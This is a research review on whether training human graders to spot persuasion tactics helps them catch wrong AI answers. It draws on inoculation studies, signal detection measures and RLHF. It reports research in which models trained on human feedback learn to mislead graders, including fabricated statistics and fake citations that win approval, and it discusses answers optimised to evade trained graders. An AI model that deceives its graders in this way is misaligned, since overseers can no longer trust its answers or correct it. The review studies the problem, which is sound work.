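# Does training people to spot persuasion tactics help them catch wrong answers from AI models?

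## How people grade AI answers and how they are trained against persuasion

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on graders, people who judge whether a model's answer is correct. Graders often work fast, on material they do not know well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set up a task of this kind. The grader saw a question, two possible answers, a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), and a short argument the model had written for the answer it picked. The grader had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

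One question about open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, was whether redirecting funds would improve the publications overall or leave publishers with more money. The model wrongly chose the second option. To support it, the model presented, as quotations, estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the economy in Britain and $16 billion in the United States. Wen and colleagues class these statistics as fabricated. The statistics were also irrelevant, since a gain to a whole economy is not a gain to publishers. The grader still approved the answer, commenting, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

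The researchers chose their graders with some care. They hired 45 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, had each of them grade ten practice arguments, and dropped those who scored badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. The 35 who remained were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and on average they used the full three minutes allowed. The questions were answerable, since the answer key came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit.

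### What the verdicts are for

Such verdicts can be used to measure how good a model is. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a request, read answers from two models and say which is better. Companies use the resulting scores to evaluate and advertise their products. Wen and colleagues point out that such feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each judgement. If those users approve wrong answers, the model looks better than it is.

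The verdicts also go into training, where mistakes do more damage. Developers cannot write down a precise formula for a good answer, so they use people's preferences as a stand-in, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers, or say which of two answers they prefer.
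2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. Developers adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. They usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting point.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes this scheme. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model first learns to imitate good example answers, and companies that use RLHF in production repeat the loop with new ratings and updated reward models.

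The third step never checks whether an answer is right. The model's score depends on what the reward model predicts people will like, and the reward model learned from people who make mistakes. If graders tend to approve wrong answers that come with a confident argument, training pushes the model towards confident arguments. This push towards whatever graders approve is called optimisation pressure, and Wen and colleagues found that it made wrong answers more convincing to their graders. For example, graders have to look up the sources to tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced, and according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), preference collection skips this laborious step.

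### Why presentation sways graders

A grader who doesn't have time to check every claim often relies on how the answer reads. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this directly with outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted how people marked errors, and people preferred the more assertive outputs. Their overall preference scores also underweighted factual accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended over three rounds of rating to judge dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

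Model-written arguments can also sway people on questions that most adults can judge without expert knowledge. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used everyday common-sense questions and collected 3,000 plausibility ratings of 200 question-answer pairs. The ratings shifted when an answer came with a model-written argument for or against it, and such arguments could steer people towards implausible answers too.

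Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) judged whether an AI's answers were correct, which is closer to grading than rating plausibility is. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation that the model wrote afterwards. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanations gave both the merits and the weaknesses of an answer.

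A model's argument can inform readers as well as persuade them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with the help of an AI's predictions. When they saw only the prediction, they agreed with 62.5% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also read a model-written explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. The short length of LSAT questions may have helped, because readers could check the explanation against the text. That is much harder with a 5,000-token passage and three minutes to read it.

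### Teaching people to recognise tactics

If presentation misleads graders, one remedy is to teach them how it does so. A persuasion tactic is a nameable device that makes a claim more believable without being evidence for it. Examples are an appeal to fear and the false dilemma, which presents two options as if no others existed. Tactic training teaches people to recognise named tactics so that they resist them later. Psychologists call it technique-based inoculation or, more loosely, prebunking, because the lesson comes before the falsehood.

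The word "inoculation" comes from a medical analogy. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compares people whose beliefs nobody disputes to someone raised in a germ-free environment. Hardly anyone argues against brushing your teeth after meals, so people hold the belief confidently but have no defence ready against a strong argument. Hearing a weakened version of the argument first ought to help them resist it, as exposure to a weakened virus helps the body resist disease.

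McGuire tried this on 168 students and four health beliefs. In the simplest version, students first read a message of about 600 words that mentioned two arguments against a belief and refuted each in detail. A strong attack on the belief followed in the same session. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 with no attack and 9.94 when students were attacked without preparation. Students who had read the refutation averaged 12.16 when the attack used the arguments they had seen refuted, but 9.96 when it used different ones, which is practically no protection. Adding reasons in favour of the belief to the refutation raised that last figure to about 11.2. McGuire also noted that earlier studies had found some protection against new arguments, though less than against refuted ones. Doubts about transfer, meaning improvement on material that differs in a stated way from the training material,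 therefore date back to the early research on the method.

Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated a companion experiment by McGuire and Papageorgis with 679 students, and again found that refutation protected beliefs better than supporting reasons or no treatment did. They describe the treatment as two steps. The first is threat, in which people have to realise that their belief is open to attack. An explicit warning can prompt this. The second is refutational pre-emption, in which people are given a weak version of the attack together with its refutation.

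McGuire's messages refuted particular arguments about particular beliefs. Later researchers wanted lessons that would apply more widely. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association (APA), distinguishes issue-based inoculation, which addresses one false claim or story, from technique-based inoculation, which addresses tactics common to many of them. An issue-based message might refute the claim that 5G towers cause COVID-19. A technique-based message would teach people to notice when someone blames an event on a secret plot, whatever the event. Only technique-based inoculation could help people grade AI answers, since nobody knows in advance which mistakes a model will make.

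Some training uses a written briefing that names a persuasion tactic, gives a weak example and explains what is wrong with it. Other training uses short videos, such as the 90-second clips about emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating that one campaign ran in YouTube's advertising slots (Komissarov, 2026, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*). Games require more effort because players produce the misleading material themselves. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains that the aim is for people to generate their own "antibodies".

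The best-known game is *Bad News*, by the researchers Roozenbeek and van der Linden. For about 15 minutes the player runs a fake-news operation on a simulated social network and tries to gather followers without losing all credibility. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, list the six techniques that players use, each of which earns a badge:

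- impersonation, or posing as a real person or organisation
- emotional language, which aims to stir up feelings such as fear or anger
- group polarisation, or setting groups against each other
- conspiracy theories
- discrediting opponents, which means attacking critics instead of answering them
- trolling, or provoking people to get a reaction

A related game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, takes about five minutes and covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* used a five-minute refresher for *Bad News*, in which players choose three of the techniques and practise them in a new scenario.

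All of this material concerns news and social media posts. Komissarov proposes inoculating people against AI errors but says nobody has tested this. He also notes that classical inoculation protects an attitude people already hold, while AI users need to learn when to trust an output. Graders need to learn this too. A student in McGuire's experiment kept the belief by resisting every attack, but a grader who resists every argument will reject correct answers along with wrong ones.

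### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that people can catch more falsehoods either by getting better at telling true from false or by simply calling more things false. To see which has happened, a researcher needs two error rates. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that a grader rejects.

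Signal detection theory uses these two rates to estimate discrimination and response bias. Suppose that each answer gives the grader a weaker or stronger impression of correctness. Correct answers give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The grader approves answers whose impressions are above some threshold. Discrimination is how well the grader separates correct from wrong answers, represented by the distance between the two groups. Response bias is the grader's general tendency to say "false" (or "true"), whether or not the answer is correct. It changes when the threshold moves, but it can also change when the impressions of both correct and wrong answers become weaker. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore warn against treating a change in bias as proof that the threshold has moved.

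The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(1 − false approval rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard-normal units, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A grader who cannot tell correct from wrong answers has a d′ of 0.

A hypothetical grader rejects 50% of wrong answers and 16% of correct ones, so d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.16) = 0 + 0.994, or about 0.99. After training on persuasion tactics, the grader rejects 69% of wrong answers but also 31% of correct ones, so d′ = z(0.69) − z(0.31) = 0.496 + 0.496, which is again about 0.99. The grader approves fewer wrong answers but is no better at telling them from correct ones. Telling the grader to be stricter could have had the same effect without any training on tactics.

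Response bias has its own measures. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham use an index called B″D, which runs from −1 for the strongest readiness to approve to 1 for the strongest readiness to reject. With a for the false approval rate and r for the false rejection rate, it is

B″D = [r(1 − a) − (1 − r)a] / [r(1 − a) + (1 − r)a]

For the invented grader it goes from −0.68 to 0, so the whole effect of the training sits in the bias.

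| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 50% | 31% |
| False rejection rate | 16% | 31% |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B″D | −0.68 | 0 |
| Right verdicts, if half of the answers are correct | 67% | 69% |
| Right verdicts, if 80% of the answers are correct | 77% | 69% |
| Wrong answers among those approved, if half of the answers are correct | 37% | 31% |

Whether the stricter grader is more useful depends on how many of the answers are wrong. The share of correct verdicts rises slightly when half the answers are wrong, but falls by eight percentage points when the model is right four times in five. A developer who worries much more about approving wrong answers than about rejecting correct ones might still want the stricter grader, even though it is no better at telling the two apart.

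*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* uses the measure in the last row of the table, which improves here even though discrimination does not. The advantage of two-sided explanations in that study could therefore come partly from greater caution. The LSAT result is harder to explain by caution, because people agreed with more of the correct answers and also corrected more of the wrong ones. A general change in suspicion would have improved one figure and worsened the other.

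d′ has a weakness of its own. It assumes that the impressions left by correct and by wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, d′ moves with the threshold and the two qualities mix again. The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids that assumption. It is the chance that a grader rates a randomly drawn correct answer above a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half, and it goes from 0.5 for guesswork to 1.0 for perfect separation. The invented grader would have an AUC of about 0.76 both before and after training, if the bell curves do hold.

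To calculate it, researchers need ratings on a scale rather than a yes or no. They treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold, plot the share of correct answers approved against the share of wrong answers approved, and measure the area under the curve. The graders in the opening example gave their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%, so researchers can plot this curve for grading too. Studies of misinformation often report a simpler measure called the discernment gap, which is the mean believability rating of true items minus that of false items. It is easy to read, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider mean ratings poorly suited to separating discrimination from bias. For instance, if false items are already rated near the bottom of the scale, a general loss of trust mainly lowers the ratings of true items, and the gap shrinks.

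All these measures of discrimination require people to judge both correct and wrong items, but early trials of tactic training did not always report results for both. *Good News about Bad News*, a controlled trial of the game with 196 participants, gives results for 18 fake headlines. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, the researchers also collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of the article. On fake headlines alone, a player who has learned to distrust every headline scores as well as one who has learned to tell fake headlines from true ones.

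## Why a wrong AI answer may show none of the taught tactics

Training people to spot persuasion tactics can only help directly when the material contains those tactics. Fake news often does, because people write it to provoke strong emotions. A model's answer can be wrong because the model gave an incorrect number, left out a fact or made a mistake partway through a calculation, and still be written as clearly as a correct answer.

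Suppose a grader has to judge answers to this question: which planet is closest to Earth on average, over many years? Many people would say Venus, but the right answer is Mercury. Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet does, but it also spends long periods on the far side of the Sun, where it is farther away than Mercury ever gets. Over time, Mercury averages about 1.04 astronomical units from Earth and Venus about 1.14. (One astronomical unit is the average distance from Earth to the Sun.)

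Here are four invented answers, all of them wrong:

1. **A taught tactic.** "It's Venus. A few attention-seekers online now claim it's Mercury, but those people just enjoy making teachers look stupid."
2. **A fabricated statistic.** "It's Venus. A 2016 NASA analysis of planetary positions since 1950 found that Venus was on average 14% closer to Earth than Mercury was."
3. **Real but selected evidence.** "It's Venus. Venus comes within about 40 million kilometres of Earth. Mars and Mercury both stay more than 50 million kilometres away."
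4. **A single false step.** "Earth orbits the Sun at 1 astronomical unit, Venus at 0.72, Mars at 1.52 and Mercury at 0.39. The average distance between two planets is the difference between their orbits. That gives 0.28 for Venus, 0.52 for Mars and 0.61 for Mercury, so the answer is Venus."

A grader who has played *Bad News* should recognise the sneer at people who say Mercury, since discrediting opponents is one of the game's six techniques. The grader then knows that the insult is no reason to believe the answer. This doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because a model that answered Mercury could sneer at people who disagree in the same way.

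The NASA analysis is harder to catch. A trained grader might notice that the whole answer relies on one source with a famous name, and lessons about fake experts might prompt the grader to search for the analysis. But a real NASA analysis would look the same on the page, so the grader would need that search to find the error.

With the selected evidence, a search could increase a grader's trust in the wrong answer, because every number in it is correct. To reject it, the grader has to notice that the closest approach is not the average distance.

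The calculation contains no insult, source or loaded word, and its arithmetic is right. Its only error is in the sentence about averages, because the difference between two orbits is roughly the smallest distance between the planets, not the average. A grader has to know that or work it out to catch the error. This is the clearest case of a tactic-free wrong answer, one that shows none of the tactics the grader was taught.

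### Selective evidence and confident tone

Whether the other answers count as tactic-free depends on what the course covered. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) lists selective evidence among the strategies that a deceptive explanation can use, along with appeals to authority, technical language and logical fallacies. A teacher can give selective evidence a name, such as cherry-picking, but the grader can't find an omission by reading the text more closely. Someone who knows nothing about astronomy can spot an appeal to fear in an answer about planets, but has little chance of spotting which facts about Venus are missing.

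The false dilemma, which tactic courses do teach, is also hard to spot without knowing the subject, though less so. If an answer compared only Venus and Mars, the grader would need to think of Mercury before objecting. Knowing the name of a device is therefore different from being able to recognise it without knowing the subject, which is the skill that graders working fast on unfamiliar material mostly need. A lesson on cherry-picking may still teach them the good habit of asking what is missing, but that is closer to checking the answer than to recognising a tactic.

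Confident tone, by contrast, does fit the definition of a persuasion tactic. Anyone can see it, it isn't evidence, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that assertive wording distorted how people marked errors. But models also sound confident when they are right, so a grader who learned to distrust confidence would distrust many correct answers.

It is also unclear how much tone contributes to persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed more minds than human persuaders, who included champion debaters. The AI systems used fewer boosters and maximisers (words like "clearly" and "completely") than the humans did, but also fewer hedges. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI systems' advantage.

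### Five degrees of transfer

Since wrong answers differ so much in what there is to recognise, a trial can show that tactic training transfers in one sense and leave the other senses open. It helps to separate five degrees:

1. **Same tactic, new content.** A grader who practised on fearmongering about COVID-19 meets fearmongering about bank failures.
2. **New tactic.** A grader who learned about fearmongering and fake experts meets a false dilemma.
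3. **Machine-written falsehood that uses tactics.** The tactics are familiar, but a language model wrote the text.
4. **Tactic-free wrong answer.** The answer shows nothing from the course, as with the faulty calculation about Venus.
5. **Answer optimised against the trained grader.** Developers have trained the model on the verdicts of graders who know the tactics. The model has had every incentive to drop the tactics these graders catch, and none to drop the errors they miss.

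The order is only rough, since a familiar tactic in machine-written text may well be easier to catch than a new tactic in a newspaper. A wrong answer with no tactic differs more from the earlier cases than they do from each other, because they all contain a tactic that at least resembles something in the lesson. When there is no tactic to spot, training can help only indirectly, perhaps by making graders slower, more suspicious or more inclined to check.

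Success at one degree is weak evidence of success at the next. In McGuire's experiment, a refutation gave people little protection even from new arguments against the same belief.

### What makes model-written text persuasive

Experiments suggest that AI models persuade people mostly by supplying many facts, or claims that look like facts, rather than through fear, false dilemmas and insults. A wrong answer may therefore persuade people without using any of those tactics.

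*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for an average of nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions. Some described a strategy, such as storytelling, moral reframing or giving plenty of facts and evidence. The most basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible.

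The instruction to give facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in over 91,000 conversations and found that strategies with more claims persuaded more people. The average correlation was 0.76, although its interval was wide (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

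Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. An automated fact-checker judged 81% of all claims accurate, and its scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores. But when the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to give facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of model, instruction and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the model made about 22 claims per conversation and got nearly 30% of them wrong.

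The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, though. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since such a small change in accuracy would probably not have moved opinion much either way. But across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors therefore seem more like a by-product of making many claims than a persuasion tactic.

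The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. The AI systems made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to a human debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People also had little sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up".

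Grading differs from these conversations, in which participants discussed political opinions that have no answer key and nobody paid them to catch mistakes. Graders looking for errors would presumably notice more of them. Still, the main source of persuasion in these conversations was a stream of specific, relevant claims. This is a problem for tactic training because *Bad News* doesn't include that technique, and good answers often contain such claims too.

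### What logic can and cannot catch

Danry and colleagues' study is closer to grading, because it asked people whether statements were true. Its 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. About half saw only a verdict, while the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. To get misleading explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the words "This is TRUE because" for false headlines and "This is FALSE because" for true ones.

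A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Participants who said they knew a lot about a topic believed false headlines slightly more than others did when shown a misleading explanation.

The researchers had also sorted the explanations by logical validity. They counted an explanation as valid if the verdict would have to be right supposing the explanation were true. One true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The model called it false, explaining that he had never visited troops there. That explanation is untrue but valid. Another true headline said that Biden's approval ratings were falling. The model called it false because conservative groups had paid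 for the poll. That explanation is invalid, since a partisan sponsor can pay for an accurate poll. It also resembles the tactic of discrediting opponents, so a trained grader might well catch it.

For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the misleading explanation was logically invalid (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people logical reasoning, though they did not test such teaching. The result for true headlines makes the case less clear, because belief was also 0.31 points lower there, although this difference was not statistically significant. A misleading explanation of a true headline argues against it, so lower belief would mean the invalid explanation misled people more. People who spotted the bad logic should have believed false headlines less and true headlines more, while a general increase in doubt would have lowered belief in both.

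Even perfect logic would not help a grader catch the error in the explanation about Poland, because the only fault there is a false premise, which has to be checked against the facts. The same goes for the Venus calculation, whose conclusion follows from its premises.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, includes a further 610 participants who rated trivia statements, which are arguably more like the factual questions that graders see. Misleading explanations had no significant effect there beyond that of the AI's verdict of "true" or "false". The verdict alone moved belief by 1.19 points on false statements and by 2.57 on true ones. A grader trained to spot persuasion tactics has very little to recognise when a model persuades people with only a verdict.

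### How much training could achieve: coverage and error ratio

The value of teaching a tactic depends on how many wrong answers contain it and on how many correct answers do. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, give a measure for each. They apply the measures to kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong, but the same arithmetic works for tactics in the text of an answer:

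coverage = wrong answers with the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers with the pattern / correct answers with the pattern

Coverage puts a limit on what training can do. Suppose graders approve half of all wrong answers. Training then cuts their approval of wrong answers that contain a taught tactic from 50% to 20%, which would be a large effect, and leaves their approval of the rest at 50%. The new false approval rate is

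coverage × 20% + (1 − coverage) × 50%

If coverage is 80%, graders approve 16% + 10% = 26% of wrong answers, so training has nearly halved the share they approve. If coverage is 20%, they approve 4% + 40% = 44%, although they have learned the same skill. Better teaching could lower the 44% only to 40%, even if graders caught every taught tactic.

The calculation also assumes that training doesn't change how graders treat tactic-free answers. Training might make them check these answers more, which would bring the approval rate for wrong answers below 44%. But a grader who looks for tactics and finds none might feel reassured. At 20% coverage, the gain disappears if approval of tactic-free wrong answers rises from 50% to 57.5%.

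The error ratio determines how many more correct answers graders reject after training. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. With a coverage of 20%, 40 of the wrong answers contain the taught tactic, and the training described above leads graders to reject 12 more of them. Suppose also that graders' approval of correct answers containing the tactic falls by the same 30 percentage points. Before training, they rejected 16% of correct answers, so they start with the same d′ of 0.99 as the grader in the earlier example.

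| Error ratio | Correct answers with the tactic | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra correct answers rejected | d′ after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 12 | 24 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 160 | 12 | 48 | 0.92 |

At an error ratio of 0.25, the tactic appears in a fifth of the wrong answers and a fifth of the correct ones. Its presence carries no information about whether an answer is wrong, so graders who act on it get worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. They also reject four correct answers for each extra wrong one they catch. At a ratio of 0.5, the tactic carries some information and d′ rises a little, but graders still reject two correct answers for each extra wrong one they catch. The total number of right verdicts rises only when the ratio is above 1.

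Stringham and colleagues use 0.5 as the cut-off for patterns worth teaching, but note that a lower ratio may justify a warning where errors are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis. Graders could also treat a tactic as a cue to check the answer instead of a reason to reject it. This would keep them from rejecting many correct answers, provided they have the time and means to check.

Adding more tactics to the course is not an easy fix, because a tactic can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. A confident tone might appear in most wrong answers, but its error ratio would probably be close to that of the model's answers in general. A crude insult might have a high error ratio but appear in hardly any answers.

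### Do AI errors carry recognisable marks anyway?

The Venus calculation was written to be hard to catch, but many real AI errors have something visibly wrong with them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the grader could have seen without looking anything up that the statistics in the wrong answer about open-access journals were irrelevant. Some of the explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment were just as open to objection.

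*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some indirect support. It summarises earlier work as showing that overt machine-written persuasion is fairly easy to identify, while subtle cues remain hard to recognise. But that summary is about detecting persuasive content, and software did much of the detecting. Detecting persuasion is different from detecting errors, because an answer can be persuasive and correct, or wrong without any attempt to persuade.

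The objection depends on high coverage. The closest available measurements come from Stringham and colleagues, who took 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted into 49 skills, and looked for skills on which a model had an error ratio of at least 0.5. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had five such skills, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. If tactics had the same coverage, the training in the example above would reduce false approval from 50% to about 39% for GPT-3.5 and to about 47% for GPT-4o.

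These figures are only a rough guide. They concern kinds of question, and a different way of sorting the problems might have covered more of the errors. Two models are too few to show that errors become more scattered as models improve, and three Claude models had between four and seven such skills each. On university-level and school-level mathematics questions from another test, every subject passed the cut-off for GPT-3.5, so together they covered all of its errors. This mostly means that the model was bad at mathematics, and a grader who acted on it would have to distrust every mathematical answer.

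For the training to help, recognisable marks also have to be rarer in correct answers, and they may not be. One true headline in Danry and colleagues' list said that Newsmax, an American news channel, planned to expand. The explanation for the correct verdict was that Newsmax supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, which doesn't show that it planned to expand. The explanation for the wrong verdict was that Newsmax had no such plans and was cutting costs, which would settle the matter if it were true. A grader judging by logic alone would choose the wrong verdict. The researchers deliberately balanced valid and invalid explanations, so their list can't show how common such cases are in ordinary AI answers.

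A simple, direct test would be to collect correct and wrong answers from one model, have people label the tactics in each without knowing which answers are correct, and calculate coverage and error ratio for each tactic the course teaches. Researchers would need to repeat the test whenever developers retrain the model, because training on graders' approval can change the arguments in its wrong answers.

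## Whether tactic training improves judgement or only raises suspicion

The coverage calculations are based on the assumption that training changes how graders treat answers containing a taught tactic and doesn't otherwise affect their judgement. Researchers have tested tactic training most often on news headlines and social media posts, and those trials give reason to doubt this assumption. The trials are only partly comparable to grading, because participants judge short news claims and not a model's answers. Researchers agree that people who play a game like *Bad News* usually trust false posts less afterwards, but disagree about whether they also trust true posts less.

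### What the early trials measured

Roozenbeek and van der Linden first tested *Bad News* in 2019, using a voluntary survey inside the game. Players rated the reliability of the same five posts before and after playing, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The researchers had written three false posts, each showing one of the game's techniques. The other two posts reported true, widely covered news.

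According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, ratings of the false posts changed by at least 0.30 standard deviations and ratings of the true posts by at most 0.04. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's d, which is unrelated to d′, and usually consider 0.2 a small effect. The result seemed to favour the game, and over 14,000 people took part, but the trial had no control group.

Most later trials added a control group, which usually played Tetris, but several focused on false items. In 2021, for instance, Maertens and colleagues showed people 18 false headlines and three true ones, then left the true ones out of their main analysis. Players still gave the false headlines lower ratings 13 weeks later if they had rated headlines in between. In a second experiment with fewer rounds of rating, the effect was negligible after nine weeks.

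### The same data with the true items included

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked for published trials of such games that had collected ratings of both true and false items. Five papers met their criteria, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*. For each participant they calculated the AUC for discrimination and B″D for response bias (higher means readier to say "false"). These are some of their results:

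| Group | People | AUC before and after | B″D before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Bad News* survey | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Good News about Bad News*, players | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Good News about Bad News*, Tetris group | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 13-week trial, players | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Nine-week trial, players | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
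| *Go Viral!* survey | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

For the 13-week and nine-week trials, the second figure is the average of all tests after the game. Every group of players in the table became significantly more inclined to say "false", while the Tetris group did not. Discrimination improved significantly only in the two large surveys.

The gain in the first survey may not mean much, because the true posts were too well known. In the *Bad News* trials, one true headline said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, and one false headline said that a salary dispute would delay the last season of *Game of Thrones*. Suppose a player rates both 7, which counts as half right in the AUC, and the game then makes the player slightly warier of anything unfamiliar. The *Game of Thrones* headline drops to 6, but the other stays at 7 because everyone has heard of the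 wall. The pair now counts as fully right and the AUC rises, but the player is no better at telling unfamiliar truths from unfamiliar falsehoods, because an unfamiliar true headline would have lost a point too.

But most of the other AUC figures also rise a little. A gain of 0.02 means that people rank two more pairs correctly out of every 100, where each pair has one true and one false item. A trial with 50 or 100 players can easily miss an improvement that small, so the reanalysis is better evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

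### Four replications with more true items

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the trial from *Good News about Bad News* with more true tweets. Four teams of psychology undergraduates in Canada each chose 24 false and eight true tweets, compared with 18 and three in the original. They tested 353 students, about half of whom played *Bad News* while the rest played Tetris. The teams asked how true or accurate the tweets were, whereas the original asked how reliable they were.

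All four teams found that the game lowered belief in false tweets, as the original study had. But belief in true tweets fell by 0.51 standard deviations, almost as much as the 0.58 for false ones. Only one team found a significantly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.04). Across the four teams, the game did not change the AUC, which measures how well people tell true tweets from false ones. The data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this ability than if it had one.

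The replications had limited power to detect a difference between true and false tweets. Graham and colleagues calculate that even if true tweets had lost no trust, the replications would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The true tweets may also have had more of the features that the game warns about than ordinary true tweets do. Since three quarters of the tweets were false, it was sensible to be suspicious, and even the Tetris players were slightly more suspicious the second time. A grader whose model is right four times in five should instead lean towards trusting its answers.

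It isn't clear which items lose the most trust after training. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, plotted the changes from four earlier papers on *Bad News* and found that items with middling ratings before the game lost trust, while items with very high ratings gained a little. But Graham's students lost more trust in tweets they had first rated as true than in tweets they had been unsure about, perhaps partly because high ratings have more room to fall. If graders reacted as Graham's students did, training would lead them to reject some correct answers they had rightly felt sure of, as well as some they had been unsure about.

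### Why a larger reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, also used signal detection theory to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. But they found that games and videos both helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news, and did not make them more suspicious overall.

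The two reanalyses cover different studies. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham considered two games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos, which may teach better or provoke less suspicion. An earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues (2023) also mixed games with other formats and found better discernment. But according to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Lu's results for the studies that both teams had analysed mostly showed lower trust in real news. The choice of studies can't fully explain why the two reanalyses disagree, though, because Simchon and colleagues report better discrimination for games too.

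Sample size probably matters as well. Seabrooke and colleagues list the effects of *Bad News* on discrimination in trials up to 2024. Apart from one Indian trial, the effect sizes they give for players lie between −0.05 and 0.20, and nearly all are above zero. Few of these trials could establish such a small gain alone, but an analysis of 37,025 people might. Both sides could therefore be roughly right about discrimination: the gain may be real but too small to show up reliably in single trials. Sample size doesn't settle the disagreement about suspicion, since the shift towards "false" was often larger than any gain in discrimination.

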